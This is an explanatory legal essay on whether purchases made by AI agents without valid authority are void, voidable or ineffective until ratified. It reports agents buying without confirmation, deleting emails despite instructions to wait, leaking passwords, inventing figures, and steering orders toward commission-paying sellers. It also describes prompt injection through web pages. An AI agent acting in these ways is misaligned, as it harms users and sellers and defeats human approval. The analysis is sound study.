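# Void or voidable: the legal effect of transactions AI agents make without valid authority

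## Background: AI agents, authority and the parties to a transaction

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding and buying a product, without a person approving each step. People and companies use agents to shop, book travel, negotiate with suppliers and send payments. Sometimes an agent buys something its user did not ask for, or spends more than the user allowed. If the user wants the money back and the seller refuses, a court or, more often, a bank's dispute department has to decide between them.

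A transaction that an AI agent makes without valid authority may be void, meaning it never had any legal effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until a party with the right to cancel it does so. It may also have no effect on the user unless the user later approves it, or it may bind the user in full. The rules that determine the outcome come mostly from agency law, the law about people who act for others. Courts developed these rules for human agents such as employees and brokers and have hardly begun to apply them to modern AI agents, so much of what lawyers write on the subject is analogy to human agents or to older, much simpler software.

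### How an agent makes a purchase

Most current agents run on a large language model, an AI model that takes instructions in ordinary language. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, describes the agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step. Surrounding software carries it out, for instance by opening a web page or filling in a form, and feeds the result back to the model, which plans again. The software can also include a checkpoint where a person has to approve an action. Without a checkpoint or some other limit in the system, the loop handles a click that orders chairs in the same way as a click that sorts them by price.

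Products of this kind are already widely used. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists several: OpenAI added a checkout to its chatbot, Perplexity stores its paying users' card details so its software can buy for them, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" sends a customer's payment and shipping details to other shops. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026 and that people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late November. But Ma also reports that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents act on customers' accounts and that Amazon will not let Muse shop on its site.

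A purchase through an AI agent usually involves four parties. The user, whom lawyers call the principal, is the person or company the agent acts for. The provider is the company that offers the agent and often also developed it. The counterparty, which agency law calls the third party, is the other side of the deal, here usually a seller. A payment firm, such as a bank or card company, moves the money. The agent is not a party, because it is software and owns nothing.

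The four parties tend to hold different evidence. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the user has a rough memory of the instruction, the provider has the prompts and logs, the seller has the order, and the payment firm has a record that someone used a valid card. All four can be truthful and still disagree about whether the user approved the purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

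### Actual authority

In agency law, whether the user approved a purchase is a question of actual authority, the power the user in fact gave the agent. Actual authority includes what the user spelled out (express authority) and what the user left unsaid but the agent could reasonably understand as necessary for the task (implied authority).

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates implied authority and its limits with the example of someone who tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The agent has implied authority to choose one. Suppose the instruction was to spend up to $100 and get the document there by 10 a.m., and the agent pays $95 for UPS although the Postal Service would have charged $75. The agent probably still acted within its authority, since the price was under the limit and the agent had a sensible reason for the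 choice. If the agent spends $150, it has exceeded its authority, and a human agent would have to pay the extra $50.

When an AI agent makes a transaction without valid authority, nobody can collect the loss from the program itself, so the loss has to fall on the user, the seller, the provider or the payment firm.

The parcel example also has a clear number in it, which many instructions lack, and even an instruction with a number leaves a lot open. If a user types "buy some office chairs, up to $2,000", the agent still has to work out whether the limit covers tax and delivery, whether it can order again next month, and whether secondhand chairs or chairs with a service contract are acceptable. A human assistant would settle most of these points from knowledge of the office, or would ask. Riedl and Desai compare this to the familiar problem in AI research that developers cannot write down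 every constraint they want a system to respect. They mention an agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. Its implied authority might be to get everything at the best cost, but that leaves unclear whether it should pay a very high price for eggs or come back without them.

Besides the user's instructions, an agent has technical permissions, such as a saved card, a login or a spending limit, which can be much broader than anything the user had in mind. A saved card that will accept a $20,000 charge is weak evidence that the user agreed to a $20,000 purchase. But Aaron Painter, an identity-verification executive, told Kiplinger for *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once a customer authorizes an AI to act, banks regard the results as the customer's responsibility. A seller may also invoke the doctrine of apparent authority, arguing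 that the user's conduct made the agent's authority look wider than it was.

### An order for too many chairs

In a hypothetical case, a company allows an agent to spend up to $2,000 on office chairs, but the agent orders $20,000 worth. The chairs cost the seller $15,000 and are worth only $5,000 to the company, which has no use for most of them. If the seller has already shipped them, returning them costs the seller $3,000.

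| What happens to the order | User | Seller | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stands and the user pays in full | Loses $15,000 | Gains $5,000 | Lose $10,000 |
| The parties cancel it before shipping | No change | No change | No change |
| The user returns the chairs for a full refund | No change | Loses $3,000 | Lose $3,000 |

These sums are correct only if the seller can still sell the chairs to someone else for at least $15,000. They also leave out the seller's expected $5,000 profit.

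Holding the company to the order wastes the most, because chairs that cost $15,000 go to a buyer who values them at a third of that. Returning them wastes less, but the seller loses $3,000 for filling what looked like a normal order, unless someone reimburses it. Cancelling before shipping costs almost nothing, so the loss depends largely on how soon someone notices the problem.

### Five ways authority can fail

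In the chair order, the company wanted chairs and let the agent buy them, but the agent exceeded its limit. Such cases are fairly easy to recognize, provided the user can prove what the limit was.

In other cases the user never gave any authority to buy. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it", and the agent places the order anyway. The chair company would be in the same position if it had asked its agent only for a list of prices and the agent had ordered chairs. A thief who orders chairs with the company's stolen password has no authority either, but that is ordinary fraud and need not involve the company's agent.

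An agent can also keep to the limit and buy the wrong thing, say $1,900 worth of bar stools, or suitable chairs with a maintenance plan that renews every year. Here it may be unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority. Someone who leaves the choice to a buyer must accept some poor choices, so a dull but usable chair is within what the user asked for, though bar stools for an office probably are not. FBT Gibbons calls disputed purchases like these "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent and the card were genuine, and the seller may have relied on both in good faith, but the result was still outside what the user expected. The firm thinks these will be harder to resolve than plain fraud, partly because the parties will disagree about which category a purchase belongs to.

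An agent may also act on authority that the user has withdrawn. Suppose the company approves the purchase on Monday and cancels it on Wednesday, but the agent places the order on Thursday. A human buyer who missed a message could do the same, but with software there can also be a technical cause. Many websites admit an agent that presents an access token, a piece of data showing that someone granted it access. Luitel explains that a token the user may have approved weeks ago can still permit a checkout today, even if the current instruction is only to search. The seller sees the valid token but not the instruction, which stays inside the provider's system. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, addresses part of the problem. It defines a class of agents whose authority is limited and revocable, and directs the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop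 ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel criticizes the bill because it would not expressly require records that connect one company's part of a transaction to the next.

An outsider may also manipulate the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as using crafted instructions in ordinary language to trick an AI system into disregarding its safeguards. The instructions can sit in anything the agent reads, including a web page or an email. In one attack it reports, a prompt injection aimed at Cline, a coding assistant, ended with thousands of computers running a rogue copy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, without their owners' consent. A seller of chairs could hide a line on a product page telling visiting agents to order ten of everything. That seller would know what had happened and could hardly claim to have relied on the order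 in good faith. But if someone else had planted the line, an honest seller would have no way to tell the order from a normal one, because it would come from the company's real agent, with its real card.

One order can involve several of these failures. For example, a hidden instruction may well be why an agent spent ten times its limit.

### Purchases and transfers that users did not approve

The best documented purchase is a grocery order from February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested Operator, an early agent from OpenAI. The NZ Herald reprinted his account. Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave it his logins for grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check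 the final price, but it moved to another site, Instacart, instead. A few minutes later his phone showed a charge. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee, and delivery, service and bag fees. The total was $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had mistakenly failed to ask for confirmation, which it was supposed to do before any purchase. It seems clear that Operator lacked authority to buy, because Fowler had asked only for a search. Instacart, however, received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card.

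A much larger loss happened in February 2026, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency with little purpose beyond speculation. The holding was about 52 million tokens, worth some $441,000. The agent's creator, who goes by Pash, explained that its session had crashed because a software tool's name was too long, according to SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site. After a restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost the recent context, including its wallet balance. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for around $40,000, and the price later rose until the same quantity was worth almost $550,000. Anyone trying to restore the parties to their original positions would have to choose among these three figures.

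The evidence about Muse is thinner. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the agent took actions they had not requested. Ma describes other alarming messages from Muse, including one that quoted an employee's bank balances, but it turned out that the model had made these up. Operator also got its total wrong when it told Fowler that the eggs had cost $19.68. An agent's account of its own dealings is therefore not very good evidence, and in a dispute the seller's order and the card statement are worth more.

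### Legal acts and technical acts

A contract, a transfer of ownership and a payment are legal acts. Their effects come from legal rules, so a court can hold that a contract never came into being or that a buyer never became the owner of the goods. Deleting a file or disclosing a password is a technical act. A court can award damages or order someone not to use what they have learned, but it cannot undo the deletion or disclosure by declaring it void.

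A refund can reverse some of what agents do but not all of it, and one job can involve both kinds of action. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports that the mathematician Hannah Fry and two collaborators gave an agent named Cass a real credit card. Cass spent $100 trying to buy paperclips, and a caller tricked it into revealing passwords and the keys that let software into online accounts. A seller could refund a purchase of paperclips, but the only remedy for the passwords was to change them. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* recounts how OpenClaw deleted emails from a Meta researcher's inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval, which a refund could not reverse either.

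If the order for $20,000 of chairs is void, the company owes nothing under the contract, but the chairs are still in its lobby and someone has to pay for transport. Lobstar Wilde's tokens are a harder case. A court might decide that the recipient never had a right to them, but that decision would not by itself change the blockchain, the shared ledger that records who holds the tokens. The recipient has also reportedly sold them to other people.

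## Void, voidable and ineffective until ratified

The company's agent ordered $20,000 of chairs on a $2,000 limit. The contract is more likely to be ineffective until ratified than void, which means that the company can still make it binding by approving it. Strictly, a contract is void only if the parties can't save it by any later choice. But lawyers use the word loosely, and if the company refuses to pay, its lawyer will probably tell the seller that the contract is void.

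The company owes nothing on the day of the order if the contract is void or ineffective until ratified. If the contract is voidable, for example because the seller lied to obtain it, the company owes the price until it cancels. Other differences appear later, when somebody wants to save the deal or the goods have already gone to another buyer.

| | Void | Voidable | Ineffective until ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
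| Effect before anyone acts | None | Fully valid | Does not bind the user |
| Who may rely on the defect | Anyone with an interest in the matter | Only the party whom the rule protects | The user, and in many countries a seller who did not know of the defect |
| By when | Usually no deadline, though claims to get money back can expire | Within a limited time, often counted from learning of the defect | The user can stay free by doing nothing, but must approve in time to keep the deal |
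| Can approval cure it? | No | Yes, and the right to cancel ends | Yes, and the contract then counts as authorized from the start |
| What a later good-faith buyer of the goods gets | Nothing | Ownership, if they bought before anyone cancelled | Nothing, unless the user approves the sale |

The deadline for cancelling a voidable act depends on the country. Under article 152 of the Chinese Civil Code, in China Justice Observer's translation, a party usually has one year from learning of the problem. The limit is 90 days if the problem was the party's own serious misunderstanding, and no one can cancel more than five years after the act. Cancellation is retroactive, so a cancelled act has no more legal force than a void one.

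French lawyers use one word, nullity, for both void and voidable contracts. In the French Ministry of Justice's English version of the Civil Code, nullity is "absolute" if the broken rule protects the public interest. Anyone with an interest can then invoke it, and the parties cannot cure it by affirming the contract. Nullity is "relative" if the rule protects only a private interest. Only the protected party can then invoke it, and that party's approval cures it. A court must declare either kind of nullity unless the parties agree on it.

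Void contracts are also easy to confuse with unenforceable ones. An unenforceable contract is valid, but a court will not make a party perform it, perhaps because a required signature is missing or the claim is too old. Under Chinese law, for example, a debtor can refuse to pay once the limitation period has run out, but cannot reclaim the money after paying anyway. Money paid under a void contract, by contrast, generally has to be returned.

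### Later buyers

Suppose the company has a second agent that sells its old laptops and is instructed to accept at least $300 for each. The agent sells fifty of them to a dealer for $100 each, and the dealer resells them to students before anyone at the company notices.

Under the basic rule of sales law, a buyer gets no better title (ownership) than the seller had. The agent had no authority to sell at $100, so unless the company had made the agent look authorized, the dealer never owned the laptops and neither do the students. The company could in principle demand the laptops back.

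Suppose the agent sold at $300, as instructed, but the dealer had lied about its identity and never paid. The company may cancel the sale, but until it does, the dealer has voidable title. Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every US state has enacted, allows a person with voidable title to pass good title to a buyer who pays and acts in good faith. The Illinois General Assembly's *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods; "entrusting"* applies this rule even if the first buyer obtained the goods through fraud punishable as larceny. So the students keep the laptops, and the company can pursue only the dealer.

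A student cannot tell these two cases apart, because in both a dealer with laptops on a shelf sold one at a normal price. The law distinguishes them by what happened earlier between the company and the dealer. With an AI agent, the only record of that may be an instruction in the provider's logs.

Core2Learn's *18.2 Title from Nonowners* names entrustment as the other main exception to the basic rule. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-403*, an owner who leaves goods with a merchant that deals in goods of that kind gives the merchant power to transfer the owner's rights to an ordinary customer. So if the company's agent has authority only to send the laptops out for repair, and the repair shop also sells used laptops, the company can lose them to one of the shop's ordinary customers even though no one had authority to sell them.

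The UCC's sales rules cover goods, so they do not settle who owns the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.

### Why an unauthorized order is usually not void

Article 2.2.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, covers almost the same situation as the chair order. The official comments in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2* give the example of a principal who allows an agent to buy a certain quantity of grain up to a certain price. The agent buys more than that and pays more per unit. The contract binds neither the principal nor the agent personally. But under article 2.2.9 the principal can ratify it, which would be impossible if it were void.

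The main national codes have similar rules. Under § 177 of the German Civil Code (translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*), a contract made without authority takes effect for or against the principal only if the principal ratifies it. Until then, German lawyers call the contract *schwebend unwirksam*, roughly "ineffective in suspense". Article 171 of the Chinese code applies the same rule to acts without authority, beyond authority and after authority has ended, all of which can occur with AI agents.

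Article 1156 of the French code has a similar effect, but its rules are more complicated. The seller cannot rely on the contract against the user, but a seller who did not know the agent lacked authority may invoke the contract's nullity. Once the user has ratified the contract, neither party can raise the defect. All these systems make an exception for apparent authority.

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. Section 4.01, as quoted in the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

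Judges and lawyers still often call unauthorized contracts void. This is accurate in that the user owes nothing before approving the contract. It is misleading if taken to mean that the user cannot keep a purchase that turned out well, or that the seller can safely ignore the order and sell the chairs elsewhere.

### How ratification works

The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, for the person who now approves (§ 4.03). In a case reported by the American Law Institute, a consumer sued five companies over an illegal text-message advertisement that another firm had sent. The court held that the companies could not have ratified the message, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. An AI agent that the user set up will normally pass this test. But if it buys through an account in the provider's name, the seller may not know that a user exists. The American rule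 lets such a hidden user ratify, but in English law only a principal for whom the agent openly claimed to act can do so, according to *Ratification* (2009) by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's main drafter.

The user must also have legal capacity to ratify (§ 4.04). If the user is under age when the agent buys something, the American test requires capacity only when the user approves the purchase, while English courts also require it at the time of the purchase.

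To ratify a transaction, the user needs to know the material facts (§ 4.06). A company that approves "the chair order" believing it cost $2,000 has not ratified an order for $20,000. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events.

A principal can approve a transaction by words or by conduct. In another example from UNIDROIT, an agent buys goods at a price above its limit. The principal receives the bill, does not object and pays by bank transfer. The payment ratifies the purchase, even if the principal tells nobody and the seller learns of the payment only from its bank. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification*, a person also ratifies an obligation tacitly by accepting its benefit while knowing that someone else incurred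 it on their behalf. So if the company learns what happened and then puts the chairs in its offices, it will struggle to argue that it never agreed.

But not every payment a user accepts is a benefit of the contract. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The opposing insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to treat it as ratification without looking further into the facts, because nothing in the client's paperwork indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement. By the same reasoning, a user who accepts a goodwill payment from an AI provider after a bad purchase has not clearly approved the purchase.

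The approval must cover the whole transaction (§ 4.07). The company cannot keep $2,000 worth of chairs and return the rest unless the seller agrees, because this would bind the seller to a contract it never made. Under Dutch law, however, a seller may have to accept partial approval as part of its duty to limit its own losses. If an AI agent placed ten separate orders for $2,000 each, the company could probably approve some and reject others, unless a court treated the ten as a single transaction. A company that ratifies also takes on responsibility for how the agent got the deal. For example, it is responsible if the agent obtained a discount by falsely telling the seller that the company was a school.

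Ratification takes effect retroactively from the moment of the order (§ 4.02). The price on that day applies, and the seller is held to any delivery date in the contract. Under the Restatement, however, ratification cannot take away rights in the goods that outsiders acquired in the meantime. If the company sold one of its laptops to an employee after the agent had sold the same laptop to someone else, approving the agent's sale would not defeat the employee's rights. France has a different rule for such double sales, under which the buyer who first takes possession in good faith wins, even if the other one bought first (article 1198).

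DeMott also explains that approving a purchase normally ends the principal's own claims against the agent, except where the principal ratified to avoid a loss. The exception goes back to a 1907 California case, *Pacific Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith*. In the Restatement's example based on that case, an agent lends a principal's money without authority, the borrower goes bankrupt, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. Filing the claim does not release the agent. Whether the provider of an AI agent could benefit from the general rule depends on whether the provider counts as the user's agent.

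### Knowledge and silence when an agent places thousands of orders

These rules assume that somebody looks at each bill and decides whether to accept it. An agent that restocks a chain of hotels may place 5,000 orders a month. At 30 seconds each, a clerk would need about 42 hours to check them, or a full working week. Most companies would rather let the invoices go through automatically.

Suppose 50 of those orders exceed a limit and the company's accounting software pays them all. In UNIDROIT's example, payment without objection is ratification, but the principal there had received the bill and could see the price. When software matches an invoice to an order and releases the money, no person decides whether to accept the excess, so it is hard to find the conscious choice that the Ninth Circuit's instruction requires. Sellers will reply that the company had every figure in its own records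 and chose not to read them.

The agent's data about a purchase should not count as the user's knowledge when deciding whether the user ratified it. Otherwise the user would know of every purchase that exceeded the agent's authority as soon as it happened, and the knowledge requirement would not protect users. A report that reaches the user can count, but a monthly total that does not show which orders broke a limit gives them very little information.

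The best rule for such cases is probably already in the Restatement. According to a comment to § 4.06, a principal can take the risk of not knowing, for example by approving an act despite facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. If the hotel company checks a sample of 100 orders and finds an excess, it has a reason to check the others. If it keeps paying without checking them, a court could fairly hold it to the orders it then approves. A company that has never seen a sign of trouble is in a better position, at least at first.

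Silence alone is weaker evidence than payment. DeMott writes that a principal who knows everything and stays silent has not consented by silence alone, but that earlier dealings can make silence count as consent. If the hotel company knowingly accepted nine oversized orders from the same supplier without complaint, the supplier can reasonably take silence about the next one as approval. Accepting those orders may also have widened the agent's authority for the future. Countries differ in how much proof they require. South African courts find ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation. Under article 140 of the Chinese code, silence counts only if a law, an agreement or the parties' earlier dealings give it that meaning. A supplier could therefore write into its terms that orders stand unless the buyer objects within a set period, for example five days.

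Users can also lose the right to deny that they approved a transaction if someone relied on the impression they gave. This is estoppel, which the Restatement covers in § 4.08. In the English case *Worboys v Carter and another*, reported in the Estates Gazette, a land agent had contracted to transfer a farm tenancy that the tenant never really wanted to give up. The tenant did not make this clear and left the other farmer with the definite impression that the deal would go ahead. The other farmer sold his own farm, and a deputy High Court judge ruled in his favor. A user whose system automatically sends a supplier the message "thank you, your order is confirmed" may create the same kind of impression, even though no person wrote to the supplier.

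### Whether the seller can withdraw first

English and American law have opposite rules on whether the seller can back out between the order and the approval.

The English rule comes from the Court of Appeal's 1889 decision in *Bolton Partners v Lambert*. Lambert made an offer to a company, and its managing director accepted without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer before the company ratified the acceptance. The court held that the ratification took effect from the time of the acceptance, so a contract already existed when Lambert withdrew, and his withdrawal had no effect.

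Lawyers attacked *Bolton v. Lambert* early. Lord Justice Fry called it a "remarkable" case that raised practical and legal difficulties, according to *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review. In a 1925 High Court of Australia case, Justice Isaacs wrote in dissent that it was not good law. The majority did not allow the party to raise the question of authority. Legal Bites' *Effect of Ratification* describes one way around the rule. If the agent accepts "subject to ratification", there is no contract until the principal approves, and the other side can withdraw until then.

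Under § 4.05 of the Restatement, by contrast, ratification comes too late once the seller has shown that it wants to withdraw. According to DeMott, this seems to hold even if the seller knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. Other systems limit the right to withdraw. A German seller may revoke under § 178 unless it knew that the agent lacked authority, and Chinese law gives this right only to sellers in good faith. The UNIDROIT Principles give it only to sellers who neither knew nor had reason to know of the lack of authority.

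The English rule has some merit. Lambert thought he had a contract from the moment of acceptance, so holding him to it gave him what he expected. Letting him escape because of a defect he hadn't known about would have freed him from a bargain by luck. The rule's weakness is that it bound Lambert while leaving the company free to walk away until it ratified.

### Waiting to see what prices do

The one-sidedness matters most for goods whose price fluctuates. Suppose a company's agent with a $2,000 limit orders $20,000 worth of memory chips, which the company could easily resell. Over the next 60 days, their total price is equally likely to rise or fall by $4,000. The company learns of the order at once but says nothing to the seller, which has not yet delivered.

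If the chips rise to $24,000, the company approves and gets $24,000 worth of chips for $20,000. If they fall to $16,000, it refuses and loses nothing. Its average gain is

½ × $4,000 + ½ × $0 = $2,000.

The seller loses the same amount on average. With a binding contract it would receive $20,000 either way, and with no contract it would hold chips worth $20,000 on average. Instead, it receives $20,000 if the price rises and keeps chips worth $16,000 if the price falls, an average of $18,000. The user in effect has a free financial option, a right to buy at a fixed price without a duty to do so. DeMott uses the same comparison and adds that the seller may meanwhile turn down other buyers because it believes it already has one.

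If a human agent had placed the order, the seller would have some protection against a fall in price. Under article 2.2.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, an agent who acts without authority and whose principal refuses to ratify owes an innocent seller the profit the seller would have made. Under German law, an agent who knew it lacked authority must either perform the contract or pay damages. These remedies don't work against software, which can't perform the contract or pay damages.

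A deadline makes the option less valuable because prices have less time to move. In a simple model where each day's price change is independent of the last, the typical change grows with the square root of time. A typical change of $4,000 over 60 days would be about $2,800 over 30 days and $1,900 over two weeks. The option would then be worth about $1,400 on average with a 30-day deadline, $970 with a two-week deadline and $260 with a one-day deadline.

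| Rules | Time to ratify | Silence after the seller's demand | Can the seller withdraw first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement (US) | Until it would be unfair to the seller | Depends on the circumstances | Yes |
| England | A reasonable time | Depends on the circumstances | No |
| Germany | Two weeks after the seller's demand | Refusal | Yes, unless it knew |
| China | 30 days after the seller's demand | Refusal | Yes, if in good faith |
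| UNIDROIT | A reasonable period that the seller sets | Refusal | Yes, if it neither knew nor should have known |

Drafters have disagreed about how to treat a principal's silence. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, another set of model rules, treated a principal's failure to answer in time as approval, and a later version went back to treating it as refusal. In French law, article 1158 allows a seller who has doubts before the contract to write to the user and ask whether the agent has authority. If the user does not answer within a reasonable time, the agent counts as authorized. An online shop could send this question automatically for unusually large orders, but it would have to make sure the question reached a person, since an agent with access to the user's email might answer it.

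A right to withdraw helps the seller only if the price rises. Then the company wants to approve the contract and the seller wants to withdraw, and whoever acts first decides the outcome. If each has an even chance of being first, the company's average gain drops from $2,000 to $1,000. If the price falls, the seller wants to keep the contract but cannot force the company to approve it. In the Netherlands, even that protection against a price rise is uncertain, because withdrawing just to get a better price elsewhere may be ineffective or breach the duty of good faith.

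The bigger weakness is that the seller can demand an answer or withdraw only if it knows something is wrong, and it cannot see the instruction that the agent broke. A dishonest company could leave its agent's limits vague or its logs unread, and look for "unauthorized" orders only after prices have dropped. With thousands of orders, it could choose which ones to reject.

The risk to sellers has some limits. A company that knew about an order and let the seller go on preparing it may have ratified it or may be estopped from denying approval, as in the farm case. If the company's conduct gave the agent apparent authority, the order was binding from the start and the company has no option to reject it. Prices for ordinary shop goods such as chairs also do not swing the way memory chip prices do. And according to DeMott, US principals rarely rely on ratification to hold a third party to a deal.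 The third party is nearly always the one arguing that the principal ratified. Her counterexample is an 1860 French case in which a company in liquidation used ratification to make an investor pay for shares. Still, an automated purchasing system could check every open order against market prices each morning, which few human buyers would have bothered to do.

### An agent that obeys its limits but serves someone else

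Suppose the chair company's agent finds suitable chairs at two shops, with the same quality and delivery time, for $1,700 and $1,900. It orders the $1,900 chairs because that shop pays the provider a 10% commission. The agent has stayed under the $2,000 limit and bought what the company asked for, but the company has overpaid by $200 and the provider has earned $190.

A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out a general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit (§ 8.01) and a specific duty not to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions (§ 8.02). But an agent's breach of its duty to the user does not by itself decide whether the sale to the user stands.

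The more common approach is to accept that the agent had authority and ask what the seller knew. One could instead argue that the agent lacked authority. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act as it does, and no buyer wants to pay $200 extra to fund a commission. But this argument would make every disloyal purchase unauthorized, even if the seller had no way to know about the commission.

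Under article 2.2.7 of the UNIDROIT Principles, the principal may cancel a contract if the agent had a conflict of interests and the seller knew or ought to have known of it. In one example, a retailer may cancel because the agent it asked to buy goods bought them from a company in which the agent is the majority shareholder. Similarly, article 1157 of the French code lets the principal have a contract annulled if the agent abused its authority to the principal's detriment and the seller knew of the abuse or could not have been unaware of it.

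The seller's knowledge matters because an honest seller has a claim to protection. It dealt with a real agent acting within its limits, and checking the agent's authority would have shown nothing wrong. The user chose the agent and can seek compensation from it or from whoever is responsible for it. A seller that knows of the commission has no such claim, particularly if it paid the commission to win the order.

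If the contract is voidable rather than void, the user can choose whether to keep it. The company may decide that it likes the chairs and only wants its $200 back. Under article 1183 of the French code, the seller can write to the user and demand a decision, and the contract stands if the user does not sue for nullity within six months. In Germany or China, by contrast, an unauthorized contract ends if the user does not answer the seller's demand.

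Some rules are stricter. Article 154 of the Chinese code makes a deal void if the agent colludes with the seller to harm the principal. Under article 1161 of the French code, a representative of a natural person may not act for two parties with conflicting interests or sell to the person represented on its own account. Such a contract is a nullity regardless of what the other side knew, unless legislation allows it or the person represented authorized or ratified it. Section 181 of the German code generally bars agents from contracting with themselves, which could matter if a provider's agent buys from the provider's own shop.

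These rules will not be simple to apply to AI agents. The software's provider receives the commission, and it is unsettled whether the provider owes the user an agent's duty of loyalty. The seller's knowledge also cannot be assumed. Many online shops pay commissions through advertising networks to whoever sent them a customer, so a shop may think it is paying a review site when it is paying the provider of the software that made the choice.

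Providers will also say that users agreed to the commissions in the terms of service. Under article 2.2.7, the user cannot cancel if they knew or ought to have known of the conflict, and a clear notice might be enough. The Restatement is stricter, because § 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific transaction or a type of transaction expected in the relationship. The chair company would not learn from a sentence such as "we may receive compensation from partners" that its agent prefers a shop that charges $200 more.

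A user's instructions can rule out a conflict of interests. In UNIDROIT's example, a client tells a bank to buy a thousand shares at the day's closing price, and the bank sells the client shares it already owns. There is no conflict because the instruction left the bank nothing to decide. Similarly, an agent can't steer the purchase if the user names the chair, the shop and the price, but the user has then done most of the work of choosing what to buy.

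## Whether software can exceed its authority in law

A contract can be ineffective until ratified only if someone made it on the company's behalf without authority. A human buyer can do that, but lawyers disagree about whether software can. Under the tool theory, the $20,000 chair order is the company's own act, so nobody exceeded any authority and the company must find another ground for escaping the contract, such as mistake. Under the agency theory, a court treats the $2,000 limit much like an instruction to an employee, and an order above it may not bind the company.

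### The tool theory

The tool theory has four steps:

1. Only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be someone's agent.
2. Software is not a legal person.
3. What software does is therefore the act of the person who uses it.
4. Authority is a power that one person gives another, so it cannot run out where only one person is involved.

The Restatement supports this view. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Under § 1.04, a "person" must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. A comment to that section calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument.

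On this theory, the company's $2,000 limit is a setting that did not work. The seller received an order from the company's account, and courts judge an order mainly by how it looks to a reasonable recipient. The contract therefore binds both sides from the start. Unless the company has a defense, such as a mistake that the law recognizes, it must pay for the chairs and loses $15,000. It also cannot wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to be bound, because the contract does not need ratification.

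The third step is the weak one. Software's inability to be an agent does not prove that everything it does is the user's act. A cat cannot be a legal agent either, but if it walked across a keyboard and submitted an order, few people would call the order its owner's act. Defenders of the tool theory can answer that the company chose to shop with this software and knew that software makes errors. That is a good answer for the chair order, but it is less convincing for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, because Fowler asked Operator only to search.

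Under the tool theory, a human agent's authority can still determine whether the company is bound. Suppose the company tells its office manager to spend up to $2,000, and the manager runs the AI agent without passing on the limit. The $20,000 order is the manager's act, and the manager had no authority to place it. Unless the company made the manager look authorized, it can refuse the chairs, and the seller can claim its lost profit from the manager. If the company's owner had run the software, the contract would have bound the company, even though the seller would have seen the same order.

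### The agency theory

The agency theory starts from the choice that the user hands over:

1. A user who delegates a choice to software does not settle the terms of the deal, as someone filling in an order form does.
2. The rules on authority decide who bears the risk when a delegate departs from its instructions.
3. These rules can do that job even if the delegate has no rights or duties of its own.
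4. An order outside the instructions should therefore not bind the user, unless the user made the software look authorized or later approves the order.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended a version of this theory in 2011. They objected that the tool theory binds users to whatever a program does, however erratic, whereas courts can use the concept of authority to set a sensible limit. They also compared software to Roman slaves, who had no legal personality but could make contracts for their masters. The comparison shows that acting for someone else does not logically require legal personality, but not that a modern judge may ignore the Restatement's definition. Roman law also needed special rules on when a master was liable.

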